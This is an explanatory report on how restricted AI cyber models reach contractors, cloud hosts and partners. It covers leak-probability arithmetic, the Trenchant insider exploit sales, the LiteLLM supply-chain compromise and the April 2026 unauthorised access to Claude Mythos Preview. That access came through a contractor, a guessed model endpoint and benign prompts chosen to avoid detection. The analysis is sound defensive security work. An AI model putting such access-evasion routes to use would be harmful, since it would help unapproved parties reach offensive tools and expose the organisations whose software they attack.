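# Supply-chain and vendor access risk in restricted AI cyber tools

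## What a restricted AI cyber tool is and who handles it

A restricted AI cyber tool is an AI model that its maker offers only to approved organisations or people because the maker considers it too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to everyone. It may be a separate model or a version of a public model with fewer safeguards. As of December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer such tools. Their approved users include software makers, security firms, a large bank and government agencies. Each of these users relies on contractors, cloud providers and software suppliers, some of whom can also access the model.

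### Finding, exploiting and patching

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that someone could use to crash it, steal data from it or take over the machine it runs on. An exploit is the input or code that does this, and a patch fixes the mistake. The models covered here can find vulnerabilities and write exploits and patches. The research group Epoch AI points out that finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are separate skills, and that an attacker needs both.

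The first example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not put on general sale. It gave the model to members of a new programme for securing important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself. The others were Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Microsoft, Apple, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

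*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how researchers tested the model at Anthropic. They put a program and its source code in a container, an isolated computing environment with no internet connection, and essentially asked the model, in a one-paragraph prompt, to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible flaws and ran the program to check them. It then reported either no bug or a bug with a proof-of-concept exploit and steps to reproduce it. Finally, another copy of the model judged whether the report was real and worth attention.

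One result was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. When two machines exchange data over the internet, the receiver can tell the sender which ranges of bytes have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of such a range was plausible, but not the start. If an attacker named a start about two billion positions away, the arithmetic overflowed and the system treated one number as both below a lower limit and above a higher one. It then tried to write to an empty memory address and crashed. The software developer Willison (2026) looked up the fix and reports in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that it added one check on the start of the range.

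A dual-use cyber capability is one that helps both defenders and attackers. For example, someone who knows which check a program is missing can use that knowledge to fix the flaw or to attack it. Exploits also have defensive uses. A maintainer who receives a working exploit knows that the bug is real, and security teams routinely break into their own servers to see what an intruder could do. A lab may not be able to build only the defensive capabilities. Carlini and colleagues did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find or exploit flaws. They attribute the skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, and say those gains made the model better at both patching and exploiting.

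The gain in exploiting flaws was more abrupt. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when the team repeated the experiment. Users also needed less expertise than before. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to run code on a remote machine overnight, and had a complete exploit in the morning. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) give the model's ability to exploit flaws as a main reason for its limited release. They worried most that it could turn separate flaws into building blocks and combine them into a complete attack.

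These accounts come from the company that makes the product, and Willison remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. He still thought the caution was warranted, partly because maintainers of open-source software said they were already receiving a surge of good bug reports written by AI. Outside evaluations also support these accounts. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, records a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks, and Epoch AI, after collecting about fifteen cyber benchmarks, judged the model a major advance in exploit development.

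Staged release means giving such a model to a small group first and widening access in steps. It is meant to give defenders time to fix what the model finds. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to favour defenders eventually, but think attackers could have the advantage in the short term if labs release carelessly. They compare the models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until something breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard defensive tool.

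### Separate models and looser safeguards

A "restricted" AI tool can be one with safeguards that limit its use, or one that organisations must apply to use. Anthropic currently sells a single model in both forms, as Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as the version with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, which anyone can use, and Mythos as the version that requires an application. The safeguards include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen traffic for risky content. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5* reports that when the first Fable came out in June 2026, requests in sensitive areas went to a weaker model, though at least 95% of sessions in early use never triggered the switch. AWS (2026), which resells both versions, described Mythos 5 as the same model without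 the classifiers.

OpenAI offers approved defenders a general-purpose model with its outer filters off, and it also trains separate cyber models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models carried out requests for advanced work such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with the filters on and 2.0% with them off. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol and trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. On these requests, nearly all of the restraint came from refusals trained into the model rather than from the filters around it. OpenAI chose hard cases, and removing the filters makes more difference to everyday defensive work. The two models differed much less in raw ability, and OpenAI rated both High for cyber capability in its risk framework, but short of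 Critical.

When a restricted model is a public model with safeguards removed, an approved user mainly receives a permission attached to an account, and anyone who gets into the account can use that permission too.

As of December 2026, Anthropic's newest restricted model is Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November alongside the public Fable 5.2. Approved security teams can also get looser safeguards on Anthropic's ordinary models, such as Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, was released on 5 November, initially to a small group of approved customers. OpenAI says it beats the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) introduced Google's specialised Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which Google pairs with a tool that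 writes and checks patches. Shao reports that Google has also begun offering vetted defenders its larger general-purpose model, Gemini 4 Argon, without the cyber guardrails.

### Hosted access and the weights

Approved users of these models get hosted access, which means they send text to computers that the lab or a cloud company runs and get text back. The model itself, a very large set of numbers called weights that training produces, stays on those computers.

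A provider can therefore withdraw hosted access. Anthropic did so with Mythos 5 after its June 2026 release, and customers had no copies of the model to return or delete. The timeline in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists Mythos 5 as unavailable, then as restored for a set of US organisations after the US government lifted export controls on it.

Someone who copies a model's weights can run it on their own hardware without the filters, and the lab has no record of the use and no way to stop it. A person with a stolen login, by contrast, has to keep sending requests through the provider's systems, where somebody may notice and revoke access. Hosted access is still worth stealing, and in April 2026 people whom Anthropic had not approved gained access to Mythos Preview. Revoking access prevents further requests, but whoever used the model keeps any exploit it has already written or any list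 it has made of a company's unpatched flaws.

### The chain of parties

In corporate risk management, a third party is an outside firm or contractor with access to an organisation's systems or tools. A fourth party is a supplier to that third party and usually has no contract with the organisation itself. The labels depend on which organisation is assessing its risk. Anthropic would class a bank that uses Mythos as a third party and the bank's contractor as a fourth party. The bank would class the contractor as a third party and the company that makes the contractor's remote-login software as a fourth party.

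The chain starts with the lab's staff, who work with a model before any customer does. Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to hunt for flaws for several weeks before its announcement. Such staff can use a model without the public filters, and presumably a smaller number can access the weights.

Labs also bring in contractors. Anthropic hired professional security contractors to check bug reports by hand before sending them to the maintainers of the affected software. Carlini and colleagues looked at 198 of these reviews and found that the contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. This work may not require a login to the model, but it does involve reading precise descriptions of security holes in widely used software. Over 99% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found were still unpatched at the time, so the reports might be worth more to an attacker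 than the model.

Outside testers, such as the AI Security Institute, do get the model itself. Anthropic also had external specialists try to break the safeguards on Fable 5. To find out the worst a model can do, a tester may need it with safeguards off and connected to hacking tools and practice targets. The tests run in an evaluation environment, which is a set of isolated computers. The tester may own and secure these computers without the lab's involvement, in which case how well the isolation holds depends on the tester's engineering.

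Cloud hosts sit between the lab and many of its customers. Glasswing members could use Mythos Preview directly from Anthropic or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), Amazon limited access to an initial allow-list of organisations and to one region, in northern Virginia. A host that serves a model from its own data centres has to keep the weights there in some form. It also administers customer accounts, so an error in its allow-list could admit someone the lab never approved. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the same data-handling and access policies on every platform, but each platform has to enforce them on its own systems. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were also launch partners, so a company can be both host and user.

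Approved organisations are the next group to handle the model. They reach it with few filters, through staff accounts or an API key, a secret string that lets software use the model. They also use it on their own code, and their records of that work reveal their own weaknesses. Glasswing took in about 150 more organisations in June 2026, and Google counted over 650 partners in its programme by September.

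Whether these organisations' contractors can use the model depends on the terms and how strictly anyone enforces them. Google requires participants to limit access to employees in their internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams (penetration testers attack a system with its owner's consent). Read literally, this excludes contractors. A contractor who does get access can do whatever the account allows, and the overnight exploits at Anthropic suggest that this no longer takes much skill.

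Customers of approved organisations use restricted models only indirectly. OpenAI admits consultancies such as Accenture, KPMG and PwC, and technology companies such as Cisco and Cloudflare, as partners who use its cyber models on behalf of clients. Under OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), access to the model stays with the partner. The client may buy a managed service, in which the partner's staff run the model and hand over reviewed results, or a constrained product, which runs the model in the background and gives the client no way to direct it or see its raw output. Both arrangements give the client very little access to the model, but they expose the client to the partner, which now holds its code and a list of its unfixed flaws. The client may never have dealt with OpenAI.

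All of these parties also depend on suppliers of ordinary software, such as login services, password stores, remote-work tools and the free code libraries that engineers install by the hundred. These suppliers have no dealings with the restricted model, and most would not know that their software is used alongside one. But an intruder in a login service may be able to sign in as an approved user, and a tampered library on an engineer's laptop can read the API key stored there. A lab that approves a bank has no contract with whoever maintains that library, and the bank may not have one either.

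## Why limiting access moves risk to contractors and partners

When a lab restricts a model, most attackers can't reach it, but they have a reason to target the people who still have access, many of whom work for other companies.

### How restriction creates a target

Anyone can buy a subscription to an ordinary AI model, so a stolen login does little for a thief beyond saving the monthly fee or hiding his identity. Nobody can simply buy a restricted model, so a person the lab would never approve has to borrow, buy or steal access from someone it did approve. To that person, a login is worth about as much as the model's abilities. This is true whatever the lab's reason for restricting access. Jake Williams, a practitioner quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), suspected that Anthropic was holding back Claude Mythos Preview more for lack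 of computing capacity than for security, which would have made logins no less scarce.

There is already a market for stolen AI accounts. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes sellers who openly advertise stolen session tokens, the browser data that keeps a user logged in, along with programs that check whether a token still works. A buyer who loads a working token into a browser can often skip both the password and the second login step. Infostealers, which publishes data from the security firm Hudson Rock, reports that malware copied more than 30,000 corporate credentials related to OpenAI from infected computers. Okta and Hudson Rock both sell protection against such theft, and an ordinary stolen account still has the public filters on. But someone who came across a login to a restricted model would have little trouble finding buyers.

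Many people outside a lab can log in to its restricted models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had about 200 member organisations by June 2026. If ten people at each could use the model, 2,000 people outside Anthropic would have access. Ten is a guess, and probably a low one for companies the size of Microsoft. Each organisation that a lab admits mostly chooses its own users, and some of them may be contractors whose names the lab never sees.

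An intruder needs only one of these logins and can choose whose to target. One approved company may issue hardware keys and review its accounts every month, while another may let a project team share a password. If both accounts have the same permissions, the intruder can do as much with the model through either. Summer Fowler, another of the IANS practitioners, says a company's perimeter is "only as strong as the least-governed partner in the chain". Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that controlled release had "failed at its weakest link" after outsiders reached Mythos Preview in April with the help of a contractor's access.

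Talk of a weakest link can mislead, though, because a large number of fairly careful people can add up to a large risk too.

### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose that *n* people hold a login and that person *i* has a probability pᵢ of leaking it within a year, through carelessness, theft or intent. That person keeps it safe with probability 1 − pᵢ. If the leaks are independent, meaning that one person's leak makes nobody else's more or less likely, then the chance that everyone keeps their login safe is the product of these terms. The chance of at least one leak is whatever remains:

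P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

All the leak rates below are illustrative, not measured. Take p = 0.05% a year for everyone, which is one leak for every 2,000 people per year. With 50 holders, P is about 2.5%. With 2,000 holders it is about 63%. Nobody in the larger group is any less careful than anybody in the smaller one. (The answer is 63% rather than 100% because the one leak a year is an average: some years would have two or three and others none.)

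But people differ in how careful they are and in how well their employers protect them. The next example still has 2,000 people, but most are employees with a low leak rate and a few are contractors with a much higher one.

| Group | People | Chance of a leak per person per year | Expected leaks per year | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,900 | 0.02% | 0.38 | 32% |
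| Contractors | 100 | 0.5% | 0.50 | 39% |
| Both | 2,000 | | 0.88 | 59% |

The contractors are 5% of the people but account for 0.50 of the 0.88 expected leaks, or 57%. Halving their leak rate lowers the yearly chance of a leak from 59% to 47%. Halving the rate of all 1,900 employees lowers it only to 50%, and retraining or re-equipping that many people presumably costs a lot more. But removing every contractor would still leave a 32% chance of a leak each year, so addressing contractor risk alone is not enough.

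The 57% comes from assuming that a contractor is 25 times as likely to leak as an employee. We can expect some gap, because a contractor may work on a personal laptop, serve several clients at once, or keep an account after the project ends. If there were no gap, contractors would carry 5% of the risk, the same as their share of the people. The formula also treats each p as fixed, but a determined attacker targets holders who seem easy to compromise. This raises their leak rate above what carelessness alone would produce, so the real split could be more lopsided than the table shows.

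### Was a leak bound to happen?

David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software security company Contrast Security, argued in April 2026 that every addition to the group with access to Anthropic's Mythos model made a leak more likely. He estimated that thousands of people probably had access across the 40 or so companies that Anthropic had admitted, and said a leak "was bound to happen" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

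If 2,000 holders each have a 0.05% chance of causing a leak per year, a leak is more likely than not within the first year, and the chance rises to about 86% within two years. Even if the true rate per holder were a fifth as high, the two-year chance would be about one in three.

This argument is much weaker as an explanation of what happened in April. The outsiders reportedly got in on the day Anthropic announced the model. If 2,000 people have access and each has a 0.05% chance of leaking it per year, spread evenly over the year, the chance of a leak on any particular day is about 0.3%. For even odds of a leak on the first day, each person would need a leak rate of about 12% a year. Interest in a model surely peaks at its launch, but it would have to multiply the risk by more than 200 to produce those odds. The outsiders also reportedly got in through a contractor to Anthropic itself, while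 Lindner was counting staff at partner companies. The incident looks more like the result of one person with very weak security than of many with average security, and a shorter list of partners might not have prevented it.

Lindner went further and said, without giving evidence, that if a random online group could get in, China already had. A state intelligence service could probably do what a group of hobbyists did, but the hobbyists had a contractor among them, and a state would have had to find or recruit one.

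### Shared software and shared vendors

The formula assumes that leaks are independent, but leaks among people who rely on the same suppliers are not. Two approved companies that never deal with each other may still depend on the same ordinary software. Many approved companies could share a component like LiteLLM, a library that connects software to AI models and that attackers compromised in 2026. One intrusion at such a supplier can expose all its users at once, however careful each one is.

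Attackers stole OAuth tokens from Salesloft Drift, a sales application, according to Verizon's account as relayed by Nudge Security. An OAuth token is a standing permission that lets one piece of software act inside another on a user's behalf, without asking for a password each time. The attackers could therefore go from a single vendor into the systems of many of its customers. Nudge Security also describes a break-in at the web-hosting company Vercel, where the attacker used a stolen token that one employee had granted to an outside AI tool, Context.ai.

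A shared supplier can increase the expected number of exposed logins far more than it increases the chance of a leak. Suppose the 50 holders in the earlier example, who each have a 0.05% chance of leaking through their own mistakes, all sign in through one service with an illustrative 1% chance a year of being broken into. The chance of at least one leak is now 1 − 0.99 × 0.9753, or about 3.4%, not much higher than the earlier 2.5%. But a break-in at the service exposes all 50 logins together. The expected number of exposed logins per year is 0.025 from individual mistakes and 0.5 from the service, so the service accounts for about 95% of them. Cutting the list from 50 holders to 25 would not change the 1% chance of a break-in at the service.

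The formula can also overstate the risk. If the 0.05% already includes the risk from a shared supplier, multiplying the terms together counts the same event 50 times. If each holder's whole risk comes from that one supplier, the chance of any leak is only 0.05%, though such a leak would again expose every holder. A company that wants a useful estimate has to list its shared suppliers separately and estimate how many logins a breach of each one would expose at once. A lab would need the same list for all its partners, but each partner can supply only its own part.

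### What breach statistics can support

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), from the telecoms company Verizon, covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between October 2024 and November 2025. Third parties had some involvement in 48% of them. The share was 30% in the 2025 edition and 15% the year before, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). It varies by industry, from 61% in manufacturing to 34% in finance and insurance.

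The 48% covers three kinds of breach, according to TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, so it is not the share in which attackers used a vendor's login. In the first kind, attackers exploit a flaw in a product that the victim bought and runs itself. In the second, they break into a vendor that stores the victim's data. In the third, they break into a vendor connected to the victim's systems and cross over from there. A contractor with a login to a restricted model most resembles the third kind, and perhaps the second. A flaw in purchased software is a different problem, though a restricted model might help find and fix it.

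The 48% also cannot serve as p in the formula, because it is a share of the breaches that happened and does not measure how likely any one vendor is to have a breach. The figures predate Mythos Preview, but they support the more modest claim that intruders commonly reach organisations through their suppliers and were doing so increasingly often before restricted cyber models appeared.

Verizon's data on vendor account security bear more directly on the weakest holder. Among third-party organisations whose cloud accounts had missing or badly configured multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, only 23% fixed the problem completely. Vendors did worse with weak passwords and wrongly set permissions, taking almost eight months to resolve half of those findings, longer than the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of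 Mythos 5.2. TechTarget quotes Verizon's report as attributing many third-party incidents to missing multifactor authentication, credentials that nobody replaced in time, and accounts with more access than they needed.

Vendors' security is not necessarily worse than their clients'. Organisations in general had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on a US government list of vulnerabilities known to be under attack. There is still reason to watch vendors closely, partly because of their security habits and partly because a client or lab has less power to change those habits than its own.

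### Hacking tools that escaped before

Governments have restricted hacking tools to a few trusted users for much longer than AI labs have, and some of those tools still got out. The best-documented recent case involves Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant finds unknown flaws in software and sells exploits for them to the US government and select allies, which makes it a third-party supplier to those governments.

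Peter Williams, an Australian, used his own access to Trenchant's secure network to steal at least eight exploit components between April 2022 and August 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He became the company's general manager in October 2024, while the thefts were under way. He sold the components to a Russian broker under contracts worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and received $1.3 million. Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026) reports that the US Treasury later named the broker as Operation Zero.

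The network had no internet connection, which protected it against outsiders but not against Williams. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), drawing on the Statement of Offense filed with the court, reports that Williams downloaded the code to a portable hard drive in Washington and Sydney, moved it to a personal computer and removed anything that pointed to him or the company. When Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had one of its components, it opened an internal inquiry and had Williams oversee it. The inquiry concluded that the only person who had compromised the secure network was a former employee who had improperly gone online from an isolated device. In June 2025, while the FBI was already investigating, Williams signed a contract to sell another tool for $500,000.

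Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025, and in February 2026 the court sentenced him to 87 months in prison. Prosecutors put the company's loss at $35 million, a figure based on his own estimate for two of the eight tools. The court eventually ordered $11.3 million in restitution, according to Zero Day.

One case cannot establish how often such leaks happen, and tools that stay secret go unreported. But this case does show that the worked example separates safe employees from risky contractors too neatly. Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, ran the company and, according to prosecutors, earned over $2.25 million there while he was stealing from it. A lab that ranked holders by seniority or by their employer's security would probably have put him among the safest. Login security would not have stopped him either, since he was using his own account.

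### A copied exploit and a revocable login

Once Williams had handed over the code, Trenchant could not get it back or control who used it. Williams recognised code he had sold to the Russian broker being used by a broker in South Korea, but kept selling. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* says that foreign actors likely used the exploits against numerous victims, though it does not name any.

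Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) tracks the use of another set of tools, a kit of 23 iPhone exploits, by several different users. In February 2025, Google's researchers found a customer of a surveillance company using parts of the kit. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against visitors to Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, a criminal group operating from China had put it on a large number of fake finance sites, where it searched for cryptocurrency wallets. According to Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026), two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of the kit. Google says it is unclear how the kit spread, and the court papers that Zero Day describes do not specify what Williams stole, so they do not connect him to Coruna.

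An exploit stops working when people fix the flaw it depends on. Apple had already patched all the flaws Coruna exploited by the time Google saw the kit in use, according to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026), but the kit still worked on iPhones whose owners had not updated them. In March 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA was still ordering federal agencies to patch three of those flaws. The original owner of a copied exploit can warn the software's maker, but then has to wait for the maker to release a patch and for users to install it.

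A stolen login, by contrast, stops working for everyone who has it, including second-hand buyers, as soon as the provider cancels it. Until then, it may be worth more than any single exploit. An exploit may need changes to survive a software update, which is why the Russian broker agreed to pay Williams $10,000 a month for at least three months of follow-on support. Someone with access to a capable model could ask it for those changes or for a replacement exploit. Jeff Brown, also quoted by IANS, argues that if the means of finding unknown flaws leaks, defenders can no longer count on those flaws being scarce and expensive.

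The damage from a stolen login depends heavily on how long it goes unnoticed. If the provider cancels it within an hour, the thief may have got very little, but after a month he could have a collection of working exploits.

### Whether restriction still lowers the total

The main objection to this argument is that unrestricted release would be worse. If a lab sold a model like Mythos Preview to everyone with no safeguards, the risk of vendor leaks would disappear, but only because criminals could buy access on the first day instead of stealing a login.

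Attackers use the AI models that are openly on sale. Passwork reports that Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 threat actors whom its safeguards team had flagged between March 2025 and February 2026, before Mythos Preview was announced. Most used AI for familiar tasks. Verizon found that less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware it observed involved uncommon techniques, though it warned that this finding could be out of date by publication. A model that can write new exploits overnight would presumably have helped these attackers go beyond familiar tasks.

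A rough comparison, again with invented numbers, suggests how much restriction could reduce risk. Suppose that 800 attackers would use the model if anyone could buy it. Under restriction, the table gives 0.88 expected leaks a year. If each leaked login served 20 attackers, about 18 attackers a year would use the model, or 98% fewer. All 18 would get in through a leaked login, which none of the 800 would need. Restriction would therefore lower the total risk but move what is left to contractors and partners, and a lab can't answer a vendor's complaint about that shift by pointing to the lower total.

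The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of restriction. People who steal logins are likely to be more capable and determined than the average subscriber, so 18 of them could do more than 18/800 of the harm. A lab can also offer a public version with safeguards, as Anthropic now does with Claude Fable. An attacker can then try to get around the public version's filters or steal a login to the restricted one, and will tend to pick whichever is easier. Better filters on the public model would therefore reduce misuse overall but lead more attackers to target vendors.

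The vendors also have less reason than the lab to pay for the extra protection. A small firm that checks bug reports may now guard something a foreign intelligence service would want, for the same fee as before. If its login leaks, most of the harm falls on outsiders whose software is attacked. Unless the lab or the client pays for better security or makes it a condition of access, the firm will probably keep protecting the login the same way it protects everything else.

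## The unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026) reported that a small group had been using Claude Mythos Preview without Anthropic's approval since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model. One member of the group did contract work for a vendor that tests Anthropic's models and already had permission to use some of those models. Anthropic said it was investigating. As of early December 2026, neither Anthropic nor the press appears to have published its findings or named the vendor, so most of the public account still comes from one anonymous person.

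### What the group told Bloomberg

Bloomberg's source asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. According to the passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026), the source backed up the story with screenshots and a live demonstration of the model.

According to the extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, the group belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord whose members hunt for information about unreleased AI models. They use bots to search for details that AI companies have left on unsecured websites such as GitHub, where programmers share code. To find Mythos Preview, the group guessed its online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models. The source said that a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI labs with training data, had revealed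 details of that format.

The source also had permission to use Anthropic's models and the software for evaluating them, through a company they had done contract work for. Bloomberg withheld the company's name for security reasons. Bloomberg's wording suggests that the contractor and the anonymous source are the same person. If so, the source knew first-hand how the group got in, but also had a strong reason to make the group's behaviour sound harmless.

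By this account, the group wanted to play with new models and had no interest in causing damage. It gave Mythos Preview no cybersecurity prompts and asked for things like simple websites. The source said the group chose such tasks to avoid detection by Anthropic, which makes the lack of cybersecurity prompts less reassuring. The group also claimed to have access to many other unreleased Anthropic models.

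The live demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model while Bloomberg's reporters watched. It is much weaker evidence that the access began on 7 April, and it can't show what anyone typed in the two weeks before the demonstration. Usage records could settle that, but only Anthropic, the vendor or a cloud host would have them. Quiroz-Gutierrez, summarising Bloomberg on 23 April, wrote that the group still had access.

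Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, as The Standard's *Anthropics Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users* reports, but some later accounts get the date wrong. Breached.company's *Mythos Inside*, for example, puts both the launch and the break-in on 10 April.

### What Anthropic confirmed

An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" to Mythos Preview through one of its third-party vendor environments. The company added that it had no evidence the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

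Anthropic therefore confirmed an investigation and said where the alleged access took place. It did not confirm or deny that the group had got in, the day it did so, or the method it used. Its statement about having no evidence came early in the investigation, and Anthropic did not say whether it had complete records by then or was still waiting for a vendor to send its logs. The lack of evidence would be much more informative if the records were complete.

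The group's claim about other unreleased models and Anthropic's statement could both be true. A testing firm might well use several unreleased models from the same environment, and someone with access to that environment could reach all of them without accessing anything else at Anthropic.

The Next Web attributes the access to a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those of a vendor with login details. That is plausible, but the phrase "vendor environment" isn't enough to confirm it. Mythos Preview runs on Anthropic's or a cloud company's computers, so even a request from a vendor's laptop only works if those computers accept it. It is unclear from the public accounts whether Anthropic or the vendor decided which models a tester's login could open.

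Jungco wrote in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that the full scope of the access was unclear, and relayed a report that it was also unclear which vendor was involved. Nobody seems to have clarified either point since. It is also not public how many people used the model, when Anthropic cut them off, or whether anyone outside the group got in the same way.

Daring Fireball wrote that either Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed and the access was a "colossal screw up", or the company had exaggerated the danger. The group's restraint, if the source described it truthfully, is weak evidence of how dangerous the model is, because a model that is dangerous in some hands can do little harm when hobbyists use it to build websites. But it means Anthropic was relying on the goodwill of people it had not chosen.

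### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The breach at Mercor started with Trivy, a tool made by the company Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. A hacking group called TeamPCP exploited a vulnerability in Trivy, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). The open-source library LiteLLM used Trivy, and its build pipeline, the system that tests and assembles its code, automatically installed the compromised version. This let the attackers insert malicious code into LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 and publish them on PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers download packages.

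*Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* (paddo, 2026) dates this to 24 March 2026. The two versions were available for about 40 minutes, but they collected passwords and keys from the machines that downloaded them, including keys for cloud services and AI providers. Programmers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day. Even at one million a day, there would be about 28,000 downloads in 40 minutes, though some would have been of older, clean versions.

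LiteLLM could have broken this link by pinning its tools. Pinning a tool means recording the exact version to use, ideally with a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, so that the pipeline rejects anything else. The pipeline would then not have run a new version of Trivy until somebody approved it, though pinning also delays genuine security fixes. LiteLLM could also have run the scanner in a part of the pipeline without access to the publishing credentials, which a scanner does not need.

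Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* instead traces the LiteLLM breach to fake security credentials from another supplier, Delve. If these were security certificates for LiteLLM, they might explain why customers trusted the library, but they wouldn't explain how malicious code got into the package. SC Media's account is better because it names the compromised scanner and explains how that scanner got into the pipeline.

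No public estimate of the damage appeared for nearly five months. On 11 August, the security firm CloudSEK estimated that more than 2,500 organisations and around 434,000 build pipelines had been affected. It based the figures on stolen data that the attackers had left publicly accessible, as paddo describes, and cautioned that they are a reconstruction and need independent verification.

paddo and SC Media list Nvidia, Cisco and AWS among the companies possibly affected, and all three were launch partners for Mythos Preview. The theft came two weeks before the launch, so none of the stolen keys could have given access to the model on the day they leaked. But if a company later got approval for an account whose stolen key it had never replaced, the thief would have gained access too. There is no public sign that this happened. An approved company that had not noticed the download in March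 might still have been unaware of the problem in August.

LiteLLM was compromised a second time in October 2026. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that in May the company had accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. It removed the file but didn't revoke the key. An attacker used the key to take control of LiteLLM's code repositories and release another version that stole credentials. The cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of this version, which was on PyPI for about two hours.

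Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen AWS logins to see which of Amazon's AI models each account could use. If an account had belonged to a customer approved for a restricted Claude model, the same check might have revealed that model. Revoking the key in May would have prevented this attack.

### From LiteLLM to Mercor

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce data that improves AI models. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and investors have valued it at $10 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). At the start of April, about a week after the malicious LiteLLM versions came out, Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" the attack had affected. It said it had moved promptly to contain the incident and brought in outside investigators.

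Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have Mercor's data. Nolan reports that it claimed as much as four terabytes, including source code and database records, while Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, reports a claim of hundreds of gigabytes. Both figures come from the gang, which wanted Mercor to pay, and Mercor did not answer either reporter's questions about them. The gang published samples that appeared to include messages from Mercor's Slack workspace, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

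TeamPCP carried out the LiteLLM attack, and it is not clear how Lapsus$ got the data. Researchers at Wiz thought that TeamPCP had recently begun working with Lapsus$ and other extortion groups, so TeamPCP may have passed stolen logins to Lapsus$. Tom's Hardware says Lapsus$ used the LiteLLM compromise to target Mercor deliberately. Mercor faced class-action lawsuits from several groups of people whose personal details had leaked, and Meta paused its contracts with the company.

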